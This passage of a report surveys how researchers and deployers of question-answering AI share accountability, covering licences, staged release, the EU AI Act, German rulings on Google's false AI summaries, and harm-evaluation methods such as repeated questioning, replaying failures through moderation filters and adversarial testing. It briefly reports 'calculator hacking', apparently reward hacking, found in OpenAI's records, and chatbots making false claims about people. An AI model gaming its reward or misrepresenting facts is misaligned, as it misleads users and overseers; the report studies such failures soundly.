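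Finally, a small group cannot police everyone who uses its work. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they lacked the power to act on them. They tended to see this work as the job of people earlier or later in the supply chain. Even if each engineer is right about having limited control, the work may still go undone.

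Widder and Nafus think many guidelines make this worse by assuming that one person can oversee a whole system. They prefer what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman called located accountability, in which people answer for what they can see and change from their own position, including their dealings with those next to them in the chain. The university group cannot monitor a county's website, but it knows its training data and test results, and it can reply when the county asks whether the model works in Spanish.

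### Stating intended and excluded uses

The easiest way for researchers to meet this duty is to state what the model is for, what it is not for, and what they tested. A useful statement is specific enough for a deployer to notice when their planned use doesn't match it. For example, researchers could write that they tested the model only on English questions about Wikipedia articles, and that nobody should use it for legal deadlines without checking each answer against an official source.

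There is little direct evidence on whether such statements prevent harm, partly because so few exist. Only about 2% of the model cards on Hugging Face described any risks. Warnings to users have had limited success, but deployers are a more promising audience because they read the statement before building anything and can respond by running a test or choosing a different model.

Authors can also use exclusions to protect themselves. If a developer advertises a model as a general assistant and then excludes medicine, law, money and elections in the small print, the exclusions mainly shift the blame to others, as New York City's disclaimer did. An exclusion is more convincing when the authors follow it in their own demonstrations and publicity.

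### Licence terms

A licence can legally prohibit uses that researchers want to exclude. BigScience, a large research collaboration, released the language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that forbids using it to give medical advice. Anyone who passes the model on must include the same restrictions in their own terms, so in principle the ban also applies to an app developer who has never heard of BigScience.

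Restrictive licence terms often get lost. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a model went into an application, the developers dropped restrictive terms by licensing the result more permissively. Someone who then builds on the application may see no sign of the original restriction.

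An application can drop a restriction without anyone violating it. For example, one that translates menus may have lost a ban on medical advice without anyone asking it about medicine. The study also covers only open-source projects, whose licences anyone can inspect, so it doesn't show what happens inside companies. But it does show that authors cannot rely on a licence to pass a warning on to people who build on their work.

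Licence terms are also hard to enforce. Researchers would have to find out about the forbidden use and then threaten to sue, and few university groups have the money or the time. A licence may have most effect on large organisations, whose lawyers read the terms before anyone installs the software, but those organisations are probably not the most likely to use a model carelessly.

### Staged and gated release

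Authors can also release a model in stages, or only to people they approve. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because of worries about fake news and spam. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. During that time, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model. When OpenAI released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

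OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model may have prevented misuse, or the worry may have been exaggerated. Nobody can test what would have happened without the delay. It also gave OpenAI less control than it seemed to, because a staged release limits access only until somebody else builds the same thing. In August 2019, three months before the full release, two recent graduates of Brown University trained their own version of the full-size model and put it online.

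Limiting a model to approved researchers can fail quickly, because any one of them can share the files after downloading them. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted a link to the files on a public message board.

Authors can avoid this problem by offering a model only through their own interface, because nobody outside receives the files. They can see what people ask, block some uses and withdraw the model. This is the most effective option described here, but it also concentrates power the most. It is expensive to run, and outsiders can study only what the authors allow. For the university group's model, whose most likely fault is giving wrong dates, the harm to science would probably outweigh the benefit. Restricting access this way is easier to justify when malicious use could do serious damage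 and few other groups could build something similar.

### Care after release

Researchers' duty continues after release because they keep learning about their work. Datasets are a good test of how much they can still do. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets used for recognising faces and people. The creators of two of the datasets, one from Microsoft and one from Duke University, withdrew them in 2019 after criticism over privacy.

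Researchers continued to use both datasets after the official download pages were taken down. Other people had already copied the data, built new datasets from it and trained models on it, and the takedowns removed none of these. Peng and colleagues also found that unclear licences left users unsure what they could do with the data, and that derived datasets the original creators had not planned could raise concerns.

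Question-answering data can spread in the same way. Google built SimpleQA Verified from OpenAI's SimpleQA questions, so any wrong reference answer that Google's team missed would have carried over. A wrong answer about a television series does little harm, but a dataset of real medical questions would do serious harm if it turned out to identify patients, and withdrawing it would not remove the copies.

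Withdrawal is still worthwhile because it reduces new downloads. It is likely to work better if the authors leave a page explaining what was wrong, instead of a dead link, and write to the people who maintain derived versions. Peng and colleagues recommend sharing the work among dataset creators, users, conferences and others throughout a dataset's life. A conference can ask why a new paper uses withdrawn data, which the dataset's creators usually have no chance to do.

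### Who checks

Many of these duties would go undone if they depended only on researchers' consciences. Ethics boards at American universities can stop a study, but federal rules bar them from considering the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as a change in public policy. If the university group recruited 20 people to try its chatbot, the board would ask about their consent and privacy, but not about effects on voters who might use the chatbot later. If the group only trained a model on public text, the board might never review the project.

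One reason for barring boards from weighing a study's effects on society is that people disagree about which effects are harmful. A reader who responded to Hurley's post recalled a discussion at a PRIM&R meeting suggesting that some board staff would see research supporting gun control as harmful. If boards could block studies over their effects on society, they might block some for political reasons. The same reader thought the current rules still leave boards some room to consider these effects, since boards must weigh the importance of the expected knowledge, and that importance could be negative. Hurley asks whether to remove the bar or set up separate reviews, and leaves the question open.

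*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the separate review that Stanford University chose for its AI research, modelled on one at Microsoft. Researchers who apply for certain grants must write down the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The researchers receive no money until they have completed the process.

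A review tied to funding avoids two weaknesses of the NeurIPS impact statements. It comes before the work begins, when the design is still easy to change, and researchers have a strong reason to take it seriously. After the first year, every researcher in the evaluation was willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt it had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The result also rests on researchers' own impressions, and nobody has shown that the projects did less harm. The review covers only researchers who want that funding, and doesn't cover deployers.

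Conferences reach many more authors, but only at the end of a project. *OASES* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a question-answering paper from Renmin University of China, the company Xiaohongshu and the University of Southern California, ends with a recent version of the NeurIPS checklist. In one item, authors state whether their paper discusses positive and negative effects on society. Like ACL's guidance, this item covers harm from correct use, incorrect results and misuse. Another item covers safeguards for models or data with a high risk of misuse, such as usage guidelines, limits on access or safety filters.

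The guidance is meant to keep the burden on authors reasonable. They should report any direct path from their work to a harmful application, but someone who improves a generic training algorithm does not have to point out that others could use it to make deepfakes faster.

Zhang and colleagues present a method for training language models to search in several steps before answering. After each search, the model tries to answer the question with what it has found so far, and the search earns a reward if the answer has improved. For the item on social effects, they chose "N/A" and wrote, "This discussion is not necessary for our work." Under the guidance, "N/A" means that the work has no effect on society, and authors who choose it should explain why. Zhang and colleagues also chose "N/A" for safeguards, on the grounds that the work poses no risks that require them.

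In an example from the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper, the system had to find out where the director of the film *Legally Blonde* studied. It correctly identified Robert Luketic, but its next search returned text about two unrelated people, Robert Lukens and Robert S. Lasnik. The model gave Temple University as its interim answer and UCLA as its final one, but the correct answer was the California Institute of the Arts. Zhang and colleagues include the example to show that their method penalises unhelpful searches. They could have added a sentence warning that such a system can draw on facts about the wrong person, which is serious if the question concerns a criminal record.

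In defence of Zhang and colleagues, search systems of all kinds confuse one person with another, and a paper about a training method is only indirectly connected to any product. They were also frank when asked about statistical significance, answering "No" and writing that they had not run the tests. One paper cannot show how authors generally treat the checklist, but this contrast suggests that specific questions get more informative answers. A conference could ask, for example, which languages the authors tested and what happens when two people have similar names.

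### What the EU AI Act covers

Researchers can face legal penalties as well as rejection by a conference. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers from deployers, which use a system in the course of their work. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, even free of charge. A research group that releases a model can therefore be a provider, as can a company that sells a product built on someone else's model.

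The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This includes ordinary carelessness, such as treating a city chatbot's replies as legal advice despite a disclaimer.

The provider states the intended purpose, but under the Act, its advertising and sales materials also count. New York's promise of "trusted information" would therefore count alongside its later warning. A provider cannot turn an advertised use into misuse just by editing the instructions.

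The definition matters mostly for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to make hiring or credit decisions. Their providers must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse and describe them in the instructions. Most general chatbots and search summaries fall outside this class. Researchers also benefit from several exemptions.

| Exemption | What it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
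| Scientific research | Systems and models that people develop and use solely for scientific research and development | Ends when someone uses them for another purpose |
| Work before release | Research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service | Does not cover tests in real-world conditions |
| Open-source systems | Systems under a free and open-source licence | Does not cover high-risk or prohibited uses, or duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
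| Open-source general-purpose models | Most of the technical documentation that other providers must prepare | Does not cover the most powerful models, or duties on copyright and on summarising training data |

If the university group were in Europe, the Act would require little of it. The research exemption might end once the group offered the model to everyone for any purpose, but the open-source exemptions would probably still lift most of the group's obligations. Whoever built a chatbot on the model would have to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine. This division sensibly puts more of the burden on the people closest to the users, but it also means the Act does not generally require a small author to publish the warning about Spanish.

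The definition and the exemptions have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act scheduled the main high-risk rules for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest.

### The German rulings on Google's answers

People harmed by a false answer have so far had more success with older law. In January 2026, when anyone typed the name of a Munich publishing company into Google, it suggested adding "scam". Those who accepted the suggestion saw an AI summary that began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to dubious practices, listing subscription traps, frequent name changes and unanswered calls. The summary ended with advice on what to do. Its leading source, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

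The publisher and a related company complained through their lawyers on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar summary, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The companies went to court, and on 28 May a Munich regional court granted most of what they asked for (LG München I, 2026). It ordered Google to stop making or spreading the false claims in such summaries, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

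Google argued that it was only a search engine showing other people's information. Germany's highest civil court had ruled in 2018 that search engine operators need to act only once someone has alerted them to an obvious violation. The court reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and that their operators have no contact with the people who write the pages.

The Munich court found that neither reason applied to the summaries. People can already navigate the internet using ordinary links, so they don't need the summaries. Google could also check a summary without contacting anyone, by comparing it with its source pages. The summary had its own structure and assessments, and it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and alone could influence its algorithms, so the court treated the text as Google's own statement.

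Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that letting readers check a claim does not usually remove liability for making it. German courts already hold newspapers liable for false headlines even if the article corrects them. The judges added that the summaries would be far less useful if users had to check every link. Few users click the links, so the court was realistic about how they read.

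Another argument is that some people would otherwise have no remedy. The publisher could not sue the law firm, because the firm had never written about it. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a company could be unable to stop a false claim that took research to disprove. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this part of the ruling may matter most to search companies, since they may have to investigate complaints that are not obviously justified.

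Because Google generates a new text for each search, a claim may reappear after one answer is removed. By the time of the ruling, Google's newer summaries warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, but the court still saw a risk of repetition, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's analysis. The court also refused to limit the order to Germany, as Oxford Law Blogs notes.

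On 12 June, Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* that Google would appeal. A spokesperson said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not the way the summaries work in general. An appeal court could well narrow the ruling, which came from interim proceedings that are quicker and require less proof than a full trial.

A Berlin regional court had already reached a different result in a different kind of case, decided on 1 June (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company objected that Google's AI answers named cheaper "scent twins" of its products and linked to the sellers. The court found that Google was not using the company's trademarks in its own commercial communication, and that users would understand the answers as search results drawn from other websites.

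Grünecker thinks the Berlin and Munich rulings reflect conflicting views of what a search engine is, and prefers the Berlin view. It warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could lead companies to suppress too much. SKW Schwarz thinks the rulings may be compatible, which seems closer to the truth because the cases differed. In the Berlin case, each statement in the summary linked to a matching search result, and the legal question was whether Google was advertising perfume. In the Munich case, the harmful claims had no source.

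*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a third case, in which a colleague alerted a German doctor in August to an answer in Google's AI Mode. It stated that the doctor had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment disputes. All of this concerned another former professor. Google refused to act on the doctor's complaint, and a lawyer's letter also failed. On 24 September, a court in Aachen ordered Google to stop showing these claims, relying expressly on the Munich ruling.

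The Aachen court reasoned that Google could easily have checked the answer, because its AI would have detected the error if given the doctor's objections. This test is doubtful because a language model may also accept a false objection. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is more reliable. Neither method helps someone who never hears about the answer, and the doctor learned of it only because a colleague happened to search.

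In all three cases, Google both developed the AI and offered its answers to the public. The Munich court called Google a provider in the AI Act's sense, although it found that the Act did not apply to the dispute. The court's reasoning depends on Google offering the answers and controlling the AI that writes them. Researchers who release a model for others to download may also be providers, but they don't run the chatbots that other people build with it. These rulings therefore give little reason to expect that German courts would hold them liable for those chatbots. The reasoning is harder to apply when control is divided, as it was in New York, where the city offered the chatbot and Microsoft ran the AI service behind it.

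## Evaluation that anticipates use outside the original setting

Courts step in after a wrong answer has caused harm, but researchers and deployers can find some problems earlier by working out who might use a system, what could go wrong for them and the people around them, and how to test for it. In a small 2022 study of cooking questions, researchers took most of these steps.

### Listing users and harms

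Haduong, Gao and Smith (2023), in *Risks and NLP Design*, considered a system that would answer home cooks' questions about recipes. Recipes suit this kind of study because a cook has a clear goal, so it is usually obvious whether an answer helped. The dangers, such as injuries and allergic reactions, are also concrete.

They rated tasks by how much harm a mistake could do and how much expertise the task requires. Heart surgery rates high on both. Laundry can take some expertise, but the likely damage is a ruined jacket. They also distinguished harm from failure, since a cake that doesn't rise is disappointing but hurts nobody.

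They then wrote a questionnaire for designers. It covers who the users are, what tools and ingredients they will handle, which errors the system makes, how confident its answers should sound, and when it should decline to answer. Designers fill in what they can before the first experiment and revise their answers as they learn more.

For recipes, Haduong and colleagues expected users to range from novices to advanced cooks. The harms they listed included cuts, burns and a scorched ceiling. They worried most about questions on dietary restrictions, because a bad substitute could hospitalize or kill someone. They concluded that the system should decline such questions unless it could find a source for its answer.

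Trying out the model added to the list. When someone asked where to buy a grits mix in Beijing, GPT-3 replied that it had bought one at Trader Joe's, an American grocery chain. The answer was useless in Beijing, and it could have made the reader think that a person had written it.

The questionnaire mostly covers harm to the cook and the cook's surroundings, but the person with the nut allergy may be a dinner guest who never sees the question or the answer. Asking who else will eat the food would fill this gap with almost no extra work.

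### Asking the same question ten times

Haduong and colleagues collected 60 questions that readers had left on recipe blogs, along with the replies people had posted. They then gave GPT-3 each recipe and had it answer the question. Three people from culinary training programmes and eight online workers judged a mix of human and GPT-3 answers without knowing which were which.

GPT-3's answers satisfied raters about as well as the human answers did, and the differences were not statistically significant. The culinary experts gave their highest satisfaction rating to 53.8% of GPT-3's answers and 40.0% of the human ones, while the online workers gave it to 94.4% and 90.3%. A developer who saw only these results might well have put the system online.

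But the judges had seen only one GPT-3 answer to each question, so Haduong and colleagues generated ten for each. All ten answers were free of errors for only 8 of the 60 questions (13.3%).

One baker wanted to replace the plain flour in a cranberry cake with almond flour. The blogger had said no, because the cake would lose its structure. One of GPT-3's answers matched the blogger's, but according to three others, almond flour would work. When another cook asked how many sesame seeds it takes to make tahini, GPT-3's answers ranged from 2 tablespoons to 1.5 cups, and two of them linked to recipes that did not exist.

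Repeating a question helps catch occasional errors that a single test would usually miss. If a model gives dangerous advice one time in ten, one answer has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while ten independent answers have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The 13.3% figure makes GPT-3 look more dangerous than it was. Haduong and colleagues counted it as an error if the ten answers suggested different substitutes, even though several might work. They also counted errors by type, so the results don't show how often following GPT-3's answers would have put an allergen in someone's food. Sixty questions would be too few to settle that, because by the rule of three, even sixty answers without a dangerous mistake would be compatible with a rate as high as 5%.

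The model is long out of date, but the method would work on a current one. The method's main weakness is that nobody cooked anything, so the researchers had to infer the harms from the text of the answers.

### Changing the design

The tests contradicted two of the researchers' expectations. They had worried about the model recommending particular brands, but the judges liked such recommendations, even from a machine. They had also expected people to dislike hedged answers such as "I think it would be too sweet but you can try it", but 79% of the answers with the top satisfaction rating contained hedging, a slightly higher share than among the rest.

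Haduong and colleagues then proposed a second version of the system. It would estimate a recipe's difficulty and adjust its wording accordingly, combine several answers into one, show how uncertain it was, and remove brands and links it could not verify. It would also cite sources for as many answers as possible.

Checking answers against sources would not catch every error. One cook wanted to make a banana cake with teff, a heavy grain without gluten, as the only flour, and GPT-3 wrongly answered that it would work. Google's search results contained the same mistake, so a system that checked its answer against the web might have become more confident in it.

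They never built the second version, so nobody knows whether it would have prevented any harm. To find out, someone would have to compare cooks who used it with cooks who used the original system or the blogs.

### Drawing on past incidents

A research team can list only the harms it thinks of, and several tools are meant to help it think of more. With AHA!, a designer describes a planned system and the ways it might go wrong, and a language model writes short examples of how that could hurt particular people. While a developer writes instructions for a model, Farsight finds news of past incidents involving similar applications. It then suggests uses, affected people and harms for the developer to edit.

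Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, describe both tools and present a newer one, which matches a product with 2,034 past incidents. Their original version compares the two on eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. It then scores each incident:

relevance = σ(Σ βᵢmᵢ + βₜ × text similarity + b)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident match on feature i and 0 if they don't. The weights β set how much each match counts, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weight is 1.18 for a match on the type of technology and 0.49 for a match on how people interact with the system, such as by voice or text.

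For a digital wallet that stores receipts, RiskLens suggested an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A simpler tool that compared only the wording of the descriptions suggested an incident about how Adobe had trained its image generator. The wallet's developers would clearly learn more from the Character AI incident.

GPT-4o chose RiskLens's suggestion in 212 of 246 such comparisons (86.2%). But GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings that RiskLens learned from, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and made the same choice as GPT-4o in 86% of them.

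Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people, including graduate students and researchers, to sketch a plan for assessing a product's risks, use RiskLens, and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group, so the plans might have improved just because participants spent more time thinking about them. Participants also noticed things the eight features left out, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, such as people with allergies in the case of a recipe system. Tang and colleagues added these and other features, 13 in total.

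Language models also miss some harms when asked to predict them. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, collected 91,930 news articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries, of which 17,590 mentioned negative effects. They gave models neutral descriptions of technologies from the news and asked what harm each technology might do. GPT-4 and another model trained to follow instructions missed whole categories of harm. Models with extra training on harms reported in the news included those categories, and the best of these models, which was small, wrote answers about as good as GPT-4's.

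The gap may be partly because the instruction-following models were asked for a single harm in one sentence. Anyone limited to one harm is likely to name an obvious one, so asking for twenty might have covered more. News coverage is also selective, and all the articles were in English. Still, a team that relies on a chatbot's list should compare it with past incidents and show it to people who know the setting. For recipes, that could mean a cook and someone with a severe allergy.

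### Replaying known failures

After a failure, testers can check whether it would happen again. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents for *RealHarm* and found 68 for which enough of the conversation was public. They wrote a harmless version of each conversation by correcting only the chatbot's side. They then ran both versions through ten moderation systems, which are meant to filter out harmful messages, and three general-purpose language models used the same way.

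The table shows five of the results.

| Filter | Real failures flagged (of 68) | Harmless versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o with a list of hazards | 61 | 5 |

These are counts because the paper's "false positive rates" are the share of flagged conversations that were harmless. The paper gives LLM Guard a rate of 40%, but the filter flagged more than half of the harmless versions.

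In one failure, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot called the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake a terrorist. A filter designed to detect threats and insults can't detect that such a statement is false. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, so developers of question-answering systems should not expect a standard filter to catch their systems' most common problem. GPT-4o did much better, but its instructions listed hazards that Le Jeune and colleagues had derived from the same incidents. All the filters date from early 2025 or earlier.

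The collection leaves out failures that companies kept private. It also covers only harm to the deployer, which was reputational in almost 90% of cases. It would exclude a wrong answer that led a tenant to lose a flat but did not harm the deployer. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using such a small set as a benchmark.

Replaying a conversation is harder when the aim is to test the chatbot itself. A new system will reply differently, so the user's recorded second message may no longer make sense. Single questions avoid this problem, so a recipe team could keep the questions about Beijing, tahini and teff and ask them again after every change to the system. That would show whether an old mistake had returned, but could miss new ones.

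### Changing the wording, language and date

Users rarely repeat a tester's exact words. The cook who asked about tahini had mentioned "2-4 oil", and some of GPT-3's answers turned this into 2 to 4 tablespoons of oil or seeds. ODI, a British organisation that works on data, found that models answered questions about public services less accurately after receiving examples that were meant to help. Testers can write several versions of each question, including a vague one and one that contains a mistake.

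Testing a system in several languages can also help explain its errors. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test of six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. The chatbots had particular trouble with Hindi. Nine of the ten websites they cited most were mainly in English, which suggests they often searched English sources to answer questions in other languages. A developer might therefore improve the answers by changing the search, without retraining the model.

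Testing how the date affects a system's answers requires repeating the questions over time. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff checked the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

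Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current. Several also gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A tester in London who asked each question once could easily have missed both problems.

Asking a chatbot the same 22 questions every day for 70 days produces 1,540 answers, but these are far from independent tests. They are useful for tracking how its responses to those questions change over time, but provide little evidence of how often it is wrong in general.

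The way testers reach a model can change its answers. Most large tests send questions through the developer's programming interface, because copying thousands of answers from a chat window takes too long. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes. They put 50 questions from patients to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, asking each question three times by each route.

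With GPT-5.3, answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the programming interface. ChatGPT asked the user for more information in 76% of its answers, compared with 54% through the interface. With GPT-5.4 this difference reversed, to 52% in ChatGPT and 77% through the interface, so a tester cannot measure the gap once and correct for it. How often a chatbot asks for more information matters for patients because, in Google's SymptomAI study, chatbots that did so produced more accurate lists of diagnoses.

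When Pu and colleagues repeated a question by the same route, two answers typically shared only about 17% or 18% of the web pages that either of them cited. When the routes differed, the overlap fell to 11%. The medical content was more stable. With GPT-5.3, the overlap in diagnoses, tests and similar concepts was 65% within a route and 62% between routes, so patients may have received much the same advice in a different form. The comparison did not assess whether the advice was right.

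Pu and colleagues also tried ChatGPT's health mode, which switched on for 42 of the 50 questions. The other eight were all about someone else's health. A parent asking about a child may therefore get a different product from the one a tester examined. They want regulators to require companies to give researchers an interface that reproduces what consumers see.

### Tests with people

Some problems appear only over a whole conversation. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, point out that each reply can look harmless while the same pattern, repeated many times, makes someone dependent on the chatbot. In another case, a cook might mention a nut allergy at the start and ask about a garnish an hour later, when the system may no longer take the allergy into account.

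The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has compared scripted tests with tests by people. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes NIST's pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. One of the three tasks, planning meals, is close to the recipe study.

Each application went through three kinds of test. In the scripted test, it received fixed prompts. NIST (2025) published the prompts for the meal planner, which include requests for hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with a nut allergy and for someone with coeliac disease. In the adversarial test, testers tried to make the meal planner suggest forbidden ingredients. In the third test, ordinary users planned a meal around their own diets and then filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators read the conversations from all three tests and recorded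 problems.

The table gives the annotators' scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk of invalid or unreliable answers. Scores in different rows are not comparable because the tasks and applications differ.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Adversarial testers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
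| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

The travel planner and the television guide looked safer in tests with scripted prompts than they were with people, while the meal planner looked riskier. Developers therefore cannot assume that scripted tests always err in the same direction.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may have handled single scripted prompts poorly, or the prompts may have been unlike real requests. Missed faults can be only part of the answer, because annotators also gave the users' conversations a much lower risk score. The users' own ratings were lower still, at 2.03, so they may also have overlooked some faults. The script's request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", lends some support to the third explanation.

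The samples were small. Only eight scripted prompts covered meals, and the analysis by Greenberg and colleagues included 19 ordinary users and 51 adversarial testers. They used each application's highest score across the three kinds of test as its overall score, so the meal planner's 6.30 came from those eight prompts alone. Users said how likely they were to cook the meal, but nobody checked whether they did. NIST treats the pilot as a trial of the method and published a planning manual for such evaluations in September 2026.

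Ethics limits what researchers can test on people. They should not give peanuts to a participant with an allergy to find out whether a warning works, but they could give participants an imaginary allergy and check which ingredients they put in a shopping basket. Simulated users are another option for dangerous topics, but Ibrahim and colleagues warn that they can misrepresent minority groups, and in the Oxford trial simulated patients did much better than real people.

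Trials with people can also make later testing cheaper. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once an experiment has shown which features of an answer mislead people, developers can use a program to check new systems for those features. The recipe study found that hedging was associated with slightly higher satisfaction. If a trial showed that cooks ignore a hedged allergy warning, developers could search thousands of answers for such warnings without recruiting anyone.

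### Monitoring after release

Before releasing a model for download, developers can also test the worst case by removing its safeguards and training it for harmful tasks, since people who download it could do the same.

After deployment, the deployer can see what people ask and what they say next, which no earlier test could show. A company running a recipe system could have cooks check a random sample of answers every week, with extra checks on questions about allergies. It could also add a button for reporting mistakes and decide in advance which reports would make it switch a feature off. Such monitoring has caught things that testing missed. For example, OpenAI found from its records that "calculator hacking" was far more common than its simulation had predicted.

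In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) propose that outside evaluators combine monitoring with simulated users and expert testers. Their approach is "lifespan-calibrated", meaning calibrated to the stages of a human life, from early childhood to old age. They argue that developers test for a typical adult, and give the example of a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. The recipe study's list of users, from novice to advanced cooks, doesn't mention children either.

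The proposed monitoring scheme borrows from drug safety, where regulators watch for side effects that trials were too small or too short to reveal. Evaluators would compare each age group with its own normal pattern instead of an overall average. They would also consider severity as well as numbers, so one serious case involving a vulnerable person could trigger action even though a hundred trivial cases would not. Nobody has yet tested whether the scheme finds more harm than current practice.

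Monitoring of AI systems after deployment could be much better. Williams and Scurrell cite a study in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. They also cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI systems they were using, and only 9% of small firms did.

Incident reports add cases that a deployer misses or would prefer to keep quiet. The Stanford AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. More people used AI each year and more journalists wrote about it, so these numbers don't show whether the systems became more dangerous per use.

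Monitoring conversations will still miss most harm to third parties, such as a dinner guest's allergic reaction. The company would need another source to learn of these cases, such as complaints or reports from hospitals.

### What a small research group can afford

The table shows roughly how much work each practice took in the studies described above.

| Practice | Work involved | Within reach of a small academic group? |
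|---|---|---|
| Mapping harms with RiskLens | 1.5 to 2 hours per participant | Yes |
| Repeating questions | 600 recipe answers; 11 judges at about $20 each or $20 an hour | Yes |
| Replaying known failures | 68 public conversations | Yes |
| Asking daily | 1,540 answers per chatbot, checked by hand | Yes, with fewer questions |
| Testing with people | 70 testers, plus trained annotators | Usually only with a grant or a partner |
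| Monitoring | Continuous access to users' conversations | No |

A group that releases a model without running a service has no users to monitor, but it can still do the first three and publish its questions so that deployers can test the finished product with them. It could also use public collections of chatbot conversations, as Ceron and colleagues did for WildSEEK, though the people in them may not be typical.

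A deployer cannot claim to lack information about how its system is used, because it already holds the conversations and knows which documents, instructions and warnings accompany the model. Only OpenAI can test every combination of memory, connected medical records and personal settings that ChatGPT users have. Outsiders can judge that testing only if the company publishes its methods and lets them repeat some of it.

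### Box-ticking and delay

Foresight exercises can produce documents without making anything safer, a risk that Williams and Scurrell acknowledge for audits. They hope to avoid this by measuring coverage, the share of risks in their scheme that have a test, a baseline and a threshold for action. But a company could score 100% with bad tests, so this measure could have the same problem.

Allaham and Diakopoulos mention a related complaint that checklists are too broad and ignore differences between technologies and the people they affect. NIST has drafted a framework called TEVV-Athlon, which UMBC (2026) describes as a way to design tests around a particular system's risks. Tailoring should help, although an organisation can also tailor its tests to avoid unfavourable results.

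A better safeguard is to require a test for each listed harm that could prove it wrong. Haduong and colleagues tested their worry about brand names by asking people what they thought, and the answers contradicted it. If listing harms never changes anyone's mind or any part of the design, it has probably become a formality. Outsiders can check for this if the team publishes its original list, its tests and the changes it made.

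The objection about delay is strongest when people have no better source of answers. During each month of testing a reproductive health chatbot in Nepal, some people with questions ask nobody. The objection is much weaker for recipes, because cooks already had blogs whose answers were about as good as GPT-3's. Some of the tests are also quick. A program can generate 600 answers in very little time, and the people who judged the recipe answers mostly needed a few hours.

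A company can also release part of a system while it tests the rest. If, say, 3% of cooks' questions were about allergies, the company could decline those and answer the rest while it continued testing. It would have to watch for questions that don't mention the allergy. The cook who wanted to use only teff may have liked the taste, or may have been avoiding gluten. The blogger correctly replied that the cake needed some plain flour, but following that advice could have made someone with coeliac disease ill.
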